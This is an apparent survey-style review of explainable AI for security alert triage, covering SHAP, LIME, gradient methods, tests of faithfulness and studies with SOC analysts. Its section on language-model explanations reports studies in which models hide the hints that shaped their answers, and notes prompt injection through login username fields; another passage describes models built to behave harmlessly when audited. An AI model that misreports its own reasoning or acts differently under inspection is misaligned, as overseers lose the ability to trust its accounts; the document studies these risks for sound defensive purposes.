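| Method | Effect on data bias | Labels it needs | Closest test to a working SOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-ordered testing | Reveals it | Correct, dated labels for the whole test period | Replay of stored apps and traffic |
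| Resampling and SMOTE | Changes the mix of classes | Labels for the existing data | Stored data |
| Staged attacks | Adds examples, often unrealistic ones | Few, because the attack times are known | Test networks |
| Label cleaning | Corrects labels | A verified sample | Production system for protecting language models |
| Active learning | Adds recent examples | A few hundred correct labels a month | Analysts labelling redacted emails |
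| Drift detection | Reveals it | None until retraining | Stored malware |
| Abstention | Leaves it in place | None, or a labelled sample to set the threshold | Stored apps |

Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 studies of AI tools that filter, rank, group or explain alerts, and only a few had evidence from production systems or working analysts. These few include studies by Ban and colleagues and Aminanto and colleagues, and one of a system called DeepCASE. Ban also co-wrote the survey, but co-authors without a conflict of interest graded the survey team's own studies. Because the survey covers whole alert-screening tools, it can't show whether a particular remedy for data bias improved any of them. A SOC could measure this by running an old model and a retrained one on the same live alerts, then having analysts label a random sample of the alerts each model dismissed.

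## How explanations of an alert are produced and checked

A detector usually gives a login a single score, such as 0.95. Most tools that explain the score use feature attribution, a post-hoc method that assigns each input feature a share of it. An explanation can be wrong even when the alert is right, so researchers have also developed ways to test explanations.

### Dividing a score among its features

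For example, a model might use only two features of a login: whether it came from a country new for that user, and whether it followed repeated failed passwords.

| New country | Repeated failed passwords | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 0.15 |
| No | Yes | 0.45 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.95 |

A login from a new country after failed passwords scores 0.90 more than a login with neither feature. The country's share of that rise is unclear because a new country adds 0.10 to an otherwise ordinary login but 0.50 to one that follows failed passwords. Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1951 as a way to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here it averages what each feature adds over every order in which the features could be added. The country's share is therefore (0.10 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.30, and the failed passwords' share is (0.40 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.60, for a total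 of 0.90.

For a model with n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is a set of features that leaves out i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's score when it is given only those features. The sum covers every such set. The first bracket is the set's weight, which is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in score when feature i is added to S. With two features in total, there are two such sets, each with a weight of one half.

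Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the widely used method SHAP on this formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The shares and the starting score must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must get a share of zero, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

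Most models cannot score a login with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other logins and averages the resulting scores. It often draws those values as if the features were independent of each other. The number of feature sets to score doubles with every added feature, and 30 features give more than a billion. Kernel SHAP therefore samples some of the sets and estimates each feature's share of the score by regression. TreeSHAP is much faster but works only on decision trees. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that TreeSHAP's running time grows with the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, which is on the order of 80,000 steps for 100 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of five.

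People easily mistake a feature's share for the amount the score would change if that feature were different. The country's share is 0.30, but the score would fall by 0.50, from 0.95 to 0.45, if the country were familiar. Sarpong and Commey found much the same mistake in published applied papers, along with the claim that a feature caused the prediction. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) explains, in a discussion of intrusion detection, that the shares describe associations inside a fitted model. They do not show that those associations are good reasons for the prediction.

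### Fitting a simple model around one alert

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a year before SHAP, needs no access to the inside of a model. It only has to send inputs and read the scores. For a login it works as follows:

1. Describe the login as a list of facts that a person can read, such as "new country", each of which can be on or off.
2. Make several thousand copies of the login, each with a random selection of the facts switched off.
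3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original login.
5. Choose a small number of facts and fit a linear equation to the weighted scores. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The fit minimises Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the model's score for copy z, g(z) is the linear equation's estimate and π(z) is the weight.

The choice of weights changes LIME's explanation of the two-feature login. If LIME halves a copy's weight for each fact it switches off, the four possible logins have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and the best-fitting equation gives the country 0.37 and the failed passwords 0.67. Equal weights would give 0.30 and 0.60, the same as the Shapley values. The failed passwords rank above the country either way, but with more features, different weights can also change the ranking.

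A linear equation also fits poorly when the model's score bends sharply near the login, although LIME can measure and report the misfit. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from a large image classifier took about ten minutes.

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) argued in *LEMNA* that LIME's assumptions fail on security data. Many security models take sequences as input, such as the bytes of a program, in which the meaning of one byte depends on its neighbours, but LIME switches each item on and off independently. LEMNA fits a mixture of several linear equations instead of one, and explains the input with the equation that best matches the area around it. It also adds a penalty, the fused lasso, on differences between the coefficients of neighbouring features, so neighbouring bytes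 tend to get similar importance.

Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on a classifier for malicious PDF files and on a network that finds where functions begin in compiled programs. They reported that its explanations matched the models much better than those of earlier methods. LEMNA's fused lasso makes sense only if the features have a meaningful order. In a table of login features, "new country" may be next to "failed passwords" only because a programmer put it there.

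### Reading gradients from inside a neural network

Anyone with access to a neural network's weights can calculate how sensitive its score is to each input feature. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when one feature changes slightly. This works badly when the score has levelled off. Suppose x is the number of failed passwords, scaled so that 1 is a large number, and the score is 1 − e^(−5x), a function Sarpong and Commey use as an example. At x = 1 the score is 0.993 but the gradient is only 0.034, so the method would give the failed passwords little importance.

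Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline input, such as x = 0, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real one:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 to 1. In the example, the result is 0.993, which is the whole rise. Two related methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, pass the network's output back through its layers. LRP keeps the total constant from one layer to the next, and DeepLIFT divides up the difference between the score and a reference input's score.

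The choice of baseline can change the explanation. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching from a baseline of zeros to one of average values reversed the sign of most features' contributions. For a login, a baseline of zeros might mean port zero, no country and no browser. A typical login by the same user would be a more meaningful baseline, since the analyst wants to know what is unusual about this login.

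Gradient methods do not suit decision trees, whose scores change in steps. These methods also require the model's weights, which a company that buys its detector rarely has.

### Past cases, confidence scores and counterfactuals

A list of influential features may add little to what the analyst can already see. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) describes how eight attribution methods would explain one log entry, a failed password for the invalid user "admin" from the address 192.168.3.45. All eight pick out the username, and most add the address. None of the descriptions mentions that addresses beginning with 192.168 belong to private networks, so the attempt probably came from inside the organisation, which is what an analyst would want to know first.

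A program can also find the past alerts most similar to a new one and show how analysts resolved them. This fits the way people triage, but it repeats old errors if analysts closed those alerts without investigating them. The program may also measure similarity in a way that has little to do with what the detector used, so the past cases are more evidence about the event than an explanation of the detector's score.

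An analyst can use a confidence score to estimate how often similar alerts are real attacks, provided that the developers have corrected the score for the actual share of attacks. The score does not explain why the model raised the alert.

A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have prevented the alert. If the two-feature model raises an alert at a score of 0.50, a familiar country would have lowered the score to 0.45, and having no failed passwords would have lowered it to 0.15. Either change would have prevented the alert, although the Shapley values make the failed passwords look twice as important. With a threshold of 0.40, only the change to the failed passwords would have prevented it.

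Counterfactual methods have to be restricted to changes that could happen. For example, no login could have "new country" turned off while its network address is still in Frankfurt. A good counterfactual is also useful to intruders, who in this case would learn to connect through a proxy in the victim's own country. In *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2023) treat attackers as one of three groups who use explanations, alongside people who build models and people who work with those models.

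### Testing explanations

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, set out criteria that later work still uses:

- Descriptive accuracy is how far the model's score falls after the tester removes the features that the explanation ranks highest. Removing the failed passwords from the example login lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.15, while removing the country lowers it only to 0.45, so an explanation should put the passwords first.
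- Sparsity is the extent to which an explanation concentrates on a few features. For one malicious Android app, LRP gave 14 features a relevance above 0.2 on a scale up to 1, and LEMNA gave 2,048.
- Stability is the overlap between the top features when the same method explains the same input several times.
- Efficiency is whether explanations arrive without delaying an expert's work.
- Robustness is whether an attacker can separate the explanation from what the model did.

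They also checked completeness, which is whether a method can explain every input. They tested six methods on four neural networks, two of which detected Android malware, one malicious PDF files and one vulnerable source code. The table gives averages over the four networks.

| Method | Score remaining as top features go (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per explanation |
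|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 180 |
| SHAP (Kernel) | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 4.8 |
| Gradients | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.43 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| LRP | 0.45 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.013 |

The paper's summary lists LRP at 0.05 seconds, but that is the sum of its four individual times, while the other rows are averages. Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP. In their tests, LEMNA had worse descriptive accuracy than LIME on all four systems, although they had to write their own version of LEMNA.

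The last three methods overlap perfectly from run to run because they perform a fixed calculation, so they would return the same list every time even if it were wrong. The low overlap of LIME, LEMNA and Kernel SHAP is more informative. These methods rely on random copies of the input, and on average fewer than half of the top features were the same from one run to the next.

Those three methods also often failed to explain benign decisions. Removing features from a harmless Android app nearly always leaves another harmless app, so the random copies include too few malicious ones for comparison. On the larger Android dataset, only 31 per cent of the benign apps produced enough malicious copies. For one benign app, SHAP returned a list of zeros. This matters to a team that wants to know why its detector missed an attack, because the model has classified that attack as benign.

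Warnecke and colleagues tested a way to explain a model when the buyer cannot see its weights. They trained a second model on the first one's outputs to imitate it, then explained the second model instead. About 70 per cent of the top ten features matched those from the original for the Android model, and about 55 per cent for the PDF model. The method assumes that the buyer can query the product without limit.

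Descriptive accuracy can mislead because deleting features can create an input unlike anything in the training data. The score may then fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the features mattered. Sarpong and Commey describe several ways to address this. A tester can retrain the model without the features, which is fairer but takes much more computation. A quicker check is to replace the model's weights with random numbers. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot be describing the model. A tester can also plant a clue in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and see whether the explanation ranks it near the top. This is the only one of these tests in which the tester knows what a correct explanation should include. Sarpong and Commey add that different measures of faithfulness often rank the same explanation methods differently.

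### Comparisons on intrusion alerts

*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) uses alerts from a working SOC at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. Staff there labelled the alerts as important or irrelevant over 60 days in early 2022. The researchers trained a neural network on 16,000 alerts, half of them important, and it misclassified 15 of the 4,000 held back for testing. They then used four methods to explain 2,000 of its decisions.

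The researchers measured faithfulness by neutralising random groups of features and correlating the fall in the score with the total share that the explanation gave those features. They also asked the SOC's analysts which features matter when judging an alert, and the analysts named five, including how often the rule fires per day and how similar the alert is to others. The last column of the table shows how many of these five each method put at the top, calculated from the researchers' agreement score.

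| Method | Faithfulness (1 is best) | Largest change for a similar input | Analysts' five features among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.7 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.0008 | 3.4 |

DeepLIFT did best in all three columns. The model had about 42 features, so five chosen at random would include 0.6 of the analysts' choices on average, and every method did better than that. Kalakoti and colleagues take the agreement as validation of the explanations. It shows that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful to the model. If a model relies on features the analysts would not choose, a faithful explanation should disagree with the analysts.

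Another of their measures, the share of total attribution that goes to the analysts' features, is hard to use. For DeepLIFT it averages 0.78, with a standard deviation of 25. Attributions can be positive or negative, so the total is sometimes close to zero, and dividing by it produces very large numbers.

In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) examined how the methods alter network traffic. A randomly altered copy of a flow can have features that no real traffic has, such as TCP flags when the flow uses another protocol, or an average packet size above the flow's maximum packet size. The researchers changed LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT to avoid some or all of these impossible inputs, then compared the old and new versions on four public datasets with three kinds of model.

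Ordinary LIME had returned the same top features on every run in six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. With the impossible traffic excluded, the average overlap in those six was 0.575. The correlation that measures LIME's faithfulness changed sign in five of the 12 combinations. The neural network's average faithfulness scores changed as follows.

| Method | Ordinary version | Version that follows protocol rules |
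|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

The new version of LIME both samples and repairs copies differently, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered.

These results contradict those of Warnecke and colleagues about which method is best. Integrated Gradients came first in the 2019 tests but last for faithfulness on the Estonian alerts, while SHAP had the worst descriptive accuracy in 2019 but the best faithfulness in 2026. The findings differ partly because "SHAP" names several procedures and partly because each study measured faithfulness differently. The results also depend on the model. In *rCamInspector* (2025), a study of software that finds hidden cameras from their network traffic, SHAP was more consistent than LIME on one classifier (0.81 against 0.74) and less consistent on another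 (0.71 against 0.86). A team therefore has to test explanation methods on its own detector.

### Disagreement and correlated features

Two explanations of the same alert often list different features. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of model-method combinations on each dataset and found an average rank correlation between 0.26 and 0.31, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of these pairs involved different models, which may rely on different features. But even for the same neural network and dataset, the correlation between LIME and SHAP was −0.14. Outside security, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median correlation below 0.5, according to Sarpong and Commey.

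Correlated features are one cause of disagreement between explanations. Suppose that in a company's logins, the device and browser are always either both familiar or both new. A model uses only the device, scoring a login 0.05 if the device is familiar and 0.65 if it is new. If SHAP replaces the two features independently, it attributes the whole rise of 0.60 to the device and nothing to the browser. If it instead replaces unknown features with values that are likely given the known ones, then knowing the browser reveals the device, and each feature gets 0.30.

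Both are Shapley values, but the first shows which feature the model uses, and the second shows which features are informative. An analyst can't tell from either one whether the device or the browser is the real sign of trouble. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a Shapley value means little unless the report states how the method treats missing features.

A second model that uses only the browser would give every login that can occur the same score as the first model, but the independent version of SHAP would give it the opposite explanation. The explanations differ only because this version of SHAP also queries the models on combinations that never occur, such as a new device with a familiar browser. El-Mahmoud and colleagues proved that a method that queries only valid inputs must give the same explanation for any two models that behave identically on all valid inputs.

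### Attacks and running time

Warnecke and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits the same difference between the altered copies and real data. A model can be built to recognise the copies and behave harmlessly on them while treating real inputs differently, so LIME and SHAP explain only the harmless behaviour. An intruder could seldom do this because it requires control of the detector. It is a bigger concern for an auditor who relies on explanations to inspect a vendor's product.

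Other attacks change the input. Researchers have made slight changes to images that leave the model's answer the same but turn a gradient method's explanation into almost anything they choose. These attacks need access to the model, and they are harder in security, where an arbitrary change may break a program or produce an invalid packet. Warnecke and colleagues concluded that none of the six methods is robust, based on published attacks rather than any they ran themselves.

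El-Mahmoud and colleagues ran attacks on their neural network, then repaired the altered traffic so that it followed protocol rules. With a moderate alteration, one attack still changed the model's answer in 51.5 per cent of cases, down from 63.7 per cent before the repair. Their version of DeepLIFT was the most stable explanation method, but its explanations before and after the attack had an average similarity of only 0.45, where 1 would mean no change. They have not yet tested an attacker who plans for the repair step.

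Running time is mainly a problem for very large inputs. In the same study, the new version of DeepLIFT took 6.7 milliseconds per explanation, SHAP between 0.25 and 2 seconds, and LIME about 1.7 seconds. At LIME's speed, explaining 1,000 alerts a day takes 28 minutes of computing, which any SOC can manage. Explaining all 50,000 sign-ins that a detector scores would take almost 24 hours with LIME and under six minutes with DeepLIFT. LEMNA, however, needed about an hour to explain one Android app with 530,000 features.

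### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain an alert in ordinary sentences by rephrasing a list of feature shares, describing the evidence around the alert, or justifying a verdict they reached themselves. A reader can check a rephrased list against the original and a description of the evidence against the logs. A model's account of its own verdict is much harder to check, because the text is another output of the model and not a record of the calculation.

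In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether language models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers to general questions. When the right answer to every example in the prompt was option A, the models tended to choose A on new questions and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave hints to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Models that used a hint usually didn't mention it in their reasoning. Those models are now several generations old, and neither test involved security alerts.

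A SOC can run the same kind of test on its own tool. For the Frankfurt sign-in, it would replace the anonymising address with an ordinary one and ask the tool for a new verdict. If the verdict changes and the original explanation never mentioned the address, the explanation was unfaithful. The test needs to be repeated several times because a language model's answers vary.

Ndichu and colleagues recommend that studies of language models in alert screening report the hallucination rate, meaning how often the model makes false or unsupported statements. This is necessary but does not measure faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its verdict. For example, "The address belongs to an anonymising service" can be true, and a good reason to investigate, even if the model based its verdict on the words "high severity" in the alert's title. A true and relevant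 statement with a link to the log entry may be enough for triage, but not for an auditor who wants to know how the system reached its conclusion.

They also recommend measuring resistance to prompt injection, in which text the model reads contains instructions to it. Much of the text in a security log comes from outsiders, so an attacker can type instructions into the username field of a login page for the model to read when it explains the failed login.

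### Models simple enough to read

The alternative to a post-hoc explanation is a model that people can read. A decision tree five levels deep gives at most five conditions for any alert, and they are the actual reasons for the score. A forest of 100 such trees can give up to 500, which is why Nadeem and colleagues class single trees as interpretable and forests as black boxes. They recommend readable models in some settings, partly because explanations of a black box can mislead its developers.

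The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Four of the tests described earlier compared a simple method with a complex one, so they give a rough estimate of the difference in accuracy.

| Test | Simple method | Complex method |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on smart devices, timestamps removed (macro-F1) | Linear model, 90.6% | Model built from many trees, 92.6% |
| Android malware over two years (AUT of F1) | Drebin, a linear model, 0.58 | Neural network with the same features, 0.64 |
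| Red-team logins at Los Alamos (0.5 is guessing) | Simple baseline, 0.76 | Anomaly detector, 0.73 |
| Mirai infection on a small Wi-Fi network (attack packets caught) | Packet count, 99.6% | Kitsune's neural networks, 88.2% |

The complex method performed better in the first two tests and worse in the other two. Its lead on the smart devices is within the variation between runs, and the Mirai recording was an easy test. So the evidence doesn't show that readability consistently reduces performance, but the neural network had a real advantage on malware that changes over time.

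A simple model can still be hard to read. Drebin is linear, but it has many thousands of features. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can take in a decision to which hundreds of features contribute, even if every weight is available. An otherwise readable decision tree also becomes hard to understand if its features have numbers instead of names, which Nadeem and colleagues found in some published work. Practitioners who had to debug other people's hand-written rules reported similar problems.

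Using fewer features is a partial remedy. El-Mahmoud and colleagues used attributions to decide which features to keep. Removing 85 per cent of the features lowered the median weighted F1 of four classifiers by 0.68 points, and removing 90 per cent with a different method lowered it by 0.89. An explanation drawn from the remaining tenth is easier to follow, even if the model is still a neural network. But, as with CICIDS2017, a large drop in F1 on a rare attack could go unnoticed in the weighted average.

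A team choosing between a readable model, such as a decision tree, and a black box, such as a neural network, can test both on its own recent alerts, in time order, allowing each the same number of alerts per day. If the tree finds 18 of 20 known attacks and the neural network finds 19, the team can decide whether finding one more attack is worth losing the reasons for every alert.

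## Whether explanations help analysts decide

An explanation can describe a model faithfully without helping the person handling the alert. Researchers have studied whether explanations help by asking security staff what they want, having people judge alerts in experiments, and watching analysts use the tools. Nearly everyone interviewed likes explanations, and in experiments some kinds work better than others. But when one laboratory added explanations to its live network defence, the analysts seldom opened them.

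### What practitioners say they want

Mink and colleagues asked their 18 participants about four sample explanations, adapting the examples to each person's work. The table shows the version for a suspicious file.

| Explanation | Example | Thought it would help | Had met something like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | The file contacts a server known to control malware | 15 | 3 |
| Confidence | The model is 90 per cent confident that the file is malicious | 14 | 7 |
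| Similar examples | The file resembles three known malware files | 16 | 3 |
| History | The file appeared in earlier attacks | 16 | 4 |

These numbers don't show which explanation to build, because interviewees can easily call a sample helpful and the highest and lowest counts differ by two people. Two participants thought none of the four samples would meet their needs.

Ten participants wanted explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted them to understand the event itself. Six would have used the confidence score to check the model, but nobody mentioned using it to understand an event. One manager suggested investigating by hand any result with a confidence score below 70 per cent, partly because business people find a percentage easy to grasp. That policy would work badly unless the developers had corrected the scores for how rare attacks are.

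One manager wanted similar examples only from the past 90 to 120 days, because attackers reuse their methods within a campaign. A developer said that matches from the organisation's own environment worked best and that matches from everywhere confused people. An engineer would have used similar examples to look for contradictions. If the model flagged a packet today but had let an identical one through two weeks earlier, he would investigate both, because the earlier one might be a missed intrusion.

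Mink and colleagues conclude that explanation research has focused on checking models and neglected analysts' need for context and guidance. Their evidence is stronger for context than for guidance. Only one manager asked for recommended actions, and that manager warned that giving them is riskier than giving a general explanation. Another manager's SOC already had playbooks, approved lists of steps for each kind of event, and a tool's advice could conflict with them.

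One manager had not yet found a tool whose alerts needed no investigation. If analysts investigate every alert, an explanation saves time only by shortening the investigation.

Rastogi and colleagues asked more people similar questions. They collected 248 survey answers from SOC staff and interviewed 24 (nine in Tier 1, eleven in Tier 2 and four in Tier 3). What people wanted depended on their tier. For example, someone might fail twice to log in to a company's private network, succeed on the third try from the same suspicious address, and then start a large data transfer. A Tier 1 analyst wants a short summary, the evidence against the address and a recommended action. A Tier 2 analyst wants a timeline that links the login to other alerts. A Tier 3 analyst may want to see how the model works and how certain it is, to improve the detection.

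Interviewees rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions during live triage. One SOC manager said that a confidence percentage would mean more if the tool showed how it was calculated. Another participant complained that a popular detection product had no information about the organisation it was protecting. People with more than three years' experience had less use for step-by-step guidance but thought it would help newcomers. It seems plausible that the tiers have different needs, since their jobs differ, but the claim that Tier 3 staff want to see inside the model is based on at most four people.

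Other researchers have asked analysts to rate explanations. Ndichu and colleagues describe a system by Kaneko and colleagues that gives a language model details of the network protocol and surrounding events, then asks it to explain a low-level network event. Analysts judged these explanations more accurate and easier to act on than those the model gave without the added context. Such ratings measure which explanations analysts prefer, but not whether the explanations lead to better decisions.

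### A trust curve and a ten-alert simulation

Rastogi and colleagues make three stronger claims, each on weak evidence. The first is that participants consistently accepted less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and well supported. The evidence in the findings is a remark by one analyst, who said that extra information that was right 60 per cent of the time would still save time in about 60 per cent of cases, and that analysts would learn to spot the rest. The paper gives no survey percentages on this or any other question, so the 248 answers do not strengthen the claim.

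The second claim is that trust rises as an explanation becomes more detailed, then falls when there is too much to take in. The researchers split the interviews into short statements, coded each for how much trust it expressed and how complex an explanation it described, and averaged the trust scores at each level of complexity. The scores therefore reflect the researchers' reading of the remarks, not analysts' reactions to explanations of different lengths.

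The published ratings do not show the fall. The paper prints 20 of them, from ten analysts, with trust scored out of ten.

| Complexity of explanation | Ratings | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 4–5 | 4.75 |
| Medium | 10 | 6–7 | 6.5 |
| High | 6 | 8–9 | 8.3 |

Each of the ten analysts has two ratings, and the more complex explanation always has the higher one. Rastogi and colleagues say they left out some data for lack of space, so the missing ratings may include cases where the more complex explanation rated lower. But the coding is also inconsistent. One analyst's praise for a list of immediate actions was coded as a remark about a highly complex explanation, while another's praise for the same feature was coded as medium. Some interviewees did say that long explanations slow them down during triage. This is good evidence that they dislike long explanations, but not that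 trust peaks at a measurable level of detail.

The third claim concerns CORTEX, the researchers' proposed system, which would adjust explanations to the analyst's tier and the urgency of the alert. In a simulation, analysts triaged ten alerts with basic explanations and with CORTEX. With CORTEX, average triage time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes and analysts' reported workload fell by 18 per cent. The paper does not give the number of analysts, the order in which they used the two interfaces or how much the results varied. It describes the simulation in a boxed example among recommendations for future research, not in its methods section. If the same people judged the same ten alerts twice, practice alone could explain the 0.8-minute reduction. These figures should not count as evidence that explanations speed up triage.

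### Experiments with alerts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation in a mock-up of a SOC dashboard. Rajhans is a software manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Of the 24 participants, half were security analysts and half were graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant classified 16 alerts, four in each style, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. An AI system had made a recommendation on each alert, and two senior analysts had checked the right answers beforehand.

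The confidence style showed a probability bar. The written style gave two or three sentences that went from observation to conclusion. The counterfactual style stated, for example, that the alert would have had lower priority if the address had not been on a threat list. It sometimes included sliders for trying other values. The combined style showed the confidence bar and let participants open a written explanation underneath.

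| | Confidence | Written | Counterfactual | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust in the tool (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first decision | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Participants made 96 decisions with each style, and the best style produced about 17 more correct answers than the worst. The difference between the combined and counterfactual styles was not statistically significant, so the firmest result is that a confidence score alone helped least. Ten of the 24 participants said they glanced at the score but rarely looked at the details.

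Rajhans did not test participants without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations improve decisions, only that some styles do better than others. Participants also spent about 20 seconds on each alert, whereas a real investigation often means looking things up in several other systems.

In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested whether people decide better when a program chooses which evidence to show them. The program learns from past investigations which groups of features, such as packet counts or content details, are worth checking for a given alert. The researchers had no records from real analysts, so they trained it on the choices of simulated ones.

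The 13 participants in the user study were not SOC analysts, and only one had ever used an intrusion detection system. Each classified four alerts under each of three conditions: with all the features, with only the features the assistant selected, and with those features plus the option to restore the rest. In every condition, the screen showed SHAP-based evidence for and against each type of attack, but no recommendation.

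| | All features | Assistant's selection | Selection, with the rest available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 52) | 34 (65.4%) | 45 (86.5%) | 34 (65.4%) |
| Seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |
| Participants' confidence in their answers | 79.9% | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Trust in the explanations | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |
| Reported mental effort | 3.53 | 3.36 | 3.88 |

Participants had explanations throughout, so the gain came from showing them fewer features. Most of the 11-answer improvement came from one kind of alert, a harmless event that the underlying classifier had mistaken for an attack. Each set of four alerts included one. All 13 participants got it wrong when they saw every feature, while seven got it right with the assistant's selection. Only three different alerts of this kind appeared in the study, so the result may depend heavily on which ones the researchers drew.

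The participants' confidence matched their accuracy much better with only the selected features. With all the features, they were 80 per cent confident on average but right 65 per cent of the time. With the selected features, they were 85 per cent confident and right 87 per cent of the time. Yet they trusted the explanations slightly more with all the features, when they made more mistakes. The differences in trust are small for a sample of 13 people, but they show that trust ratings do not always rise with performance.

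Restoring the other features cancelled the gain, but this condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed. Singh and colleagues suggest that experts would make better use of the option to restore features. Participants rated their use of the explanations at about 4 out of 5 and their use of their own knowledge at about 2. Experienced analysts would probably rely on the two quite differently.

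*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a much larger trial, in which 167 working security analysts each sorted a queue of 25 emails. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The 56 people in one group saw the AI agent's verdict on each email, a short reason and information about the agent's accuracy, in a queue sorted by verdict. Comparing them with a group that did not see the verdicts shows how much the verdicts and reasons add to the effect of sorting the queue, but it cannot separate the effect of the reasons from that of the verdicts, because the same people saw both. The agent made no mistakes on the emails in the trial, so the researchers could not measure whether analysts trusted it too much.

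### Explanations in working security teams

Two older studies observed analysts using tools closer to those in a real SOC. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research laboratory, ran in live network defence. A team of 11 analysts was already using a classifier that judged whether PDF files and macros (small programs inside documents) were malicious. The researchers added a chart of the ten features that most influenced each verdict, computed with TreeSHAP. They recorded clicks and mouse movements automatically to avoid interrupting the analysts.

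Over 79 days, the classifier raised 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 for deeper investigation. In the 36 days before a new explanation chart was introduced, analysts opened an older explanation display in two of the nine promoted cases. In the 43 days afterwards, they opened the new chart in two of eight. The researchers also sent all 11 analysts a questionnaire about trust and usefulness, and one completed it.

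Nyre-Yu and colleagues report that the tool did not improve the accuracy of decisions, but they measured only whether analysts agreed with the classifier. The analysts agreed in 15 of the 16 cases where the classifier gave a definite verdict, and the remaining case was still under investigation. The published figures leave out the alerts that analysts did not promote, so it is unclear whether anyone opened an explanation before dismissing an alert. The trial is good evidence that analysts made little use of the explanations in serious cases, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the explanations would have helped.

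Use of the chart was low for several reasons. Analysts made their decisions in the incident tracking system, but the chart was in a separate file-scanning program, inside a menu they had to expand. Some had missed the one-day training. A more fundamental reason was that the classifier was one of several detection methods that often contradicted each other, and analysts could settle a case faster by looking at the file itself than by working out the reasoning behind one method.

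The researchers then interviewed three people who maintained the classifier. They had more use for explanations because their job includes finding out why the model is wrong. They also pointed out that the chart lacked a confidence score, which made predictions hard to evaluate.

For *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020) watched six US Navy analysts use two detection tools on a simulated network while a team staged attacks. Each session lasted 75 minutes. One tool, a commercial malware detector, scored files from 1 to 10 and always reported 100 per cent confidence. One analyst found this suspicious and asked why anyone should trust the score.

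The other tool, Situ, scored how unusual network activity was. The researchers explained the scoring beforehand and answered questions, but only one analyst later claimed to understand it. Some analysts confused unusual activity with malicious activity, and others did not know which high scores to investigate. On average, 57 per cent of the conclusions analysts drew with Situ mistook harmless activity for an attack, compared with 28 per cent of false conclusions with the malware detector. The gap is partly because the malware detector labelled files as malicious, while Situ left that judgement to the analyst.

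Even so, every comment about whether the analysts would use Situ at work was positive. This is a reason to be cautious about the interviews, since people can sincerely want a tool that often leads them to the wrong conclusion. A single explanation before the session was also not enough for the analysts to understand the scores.

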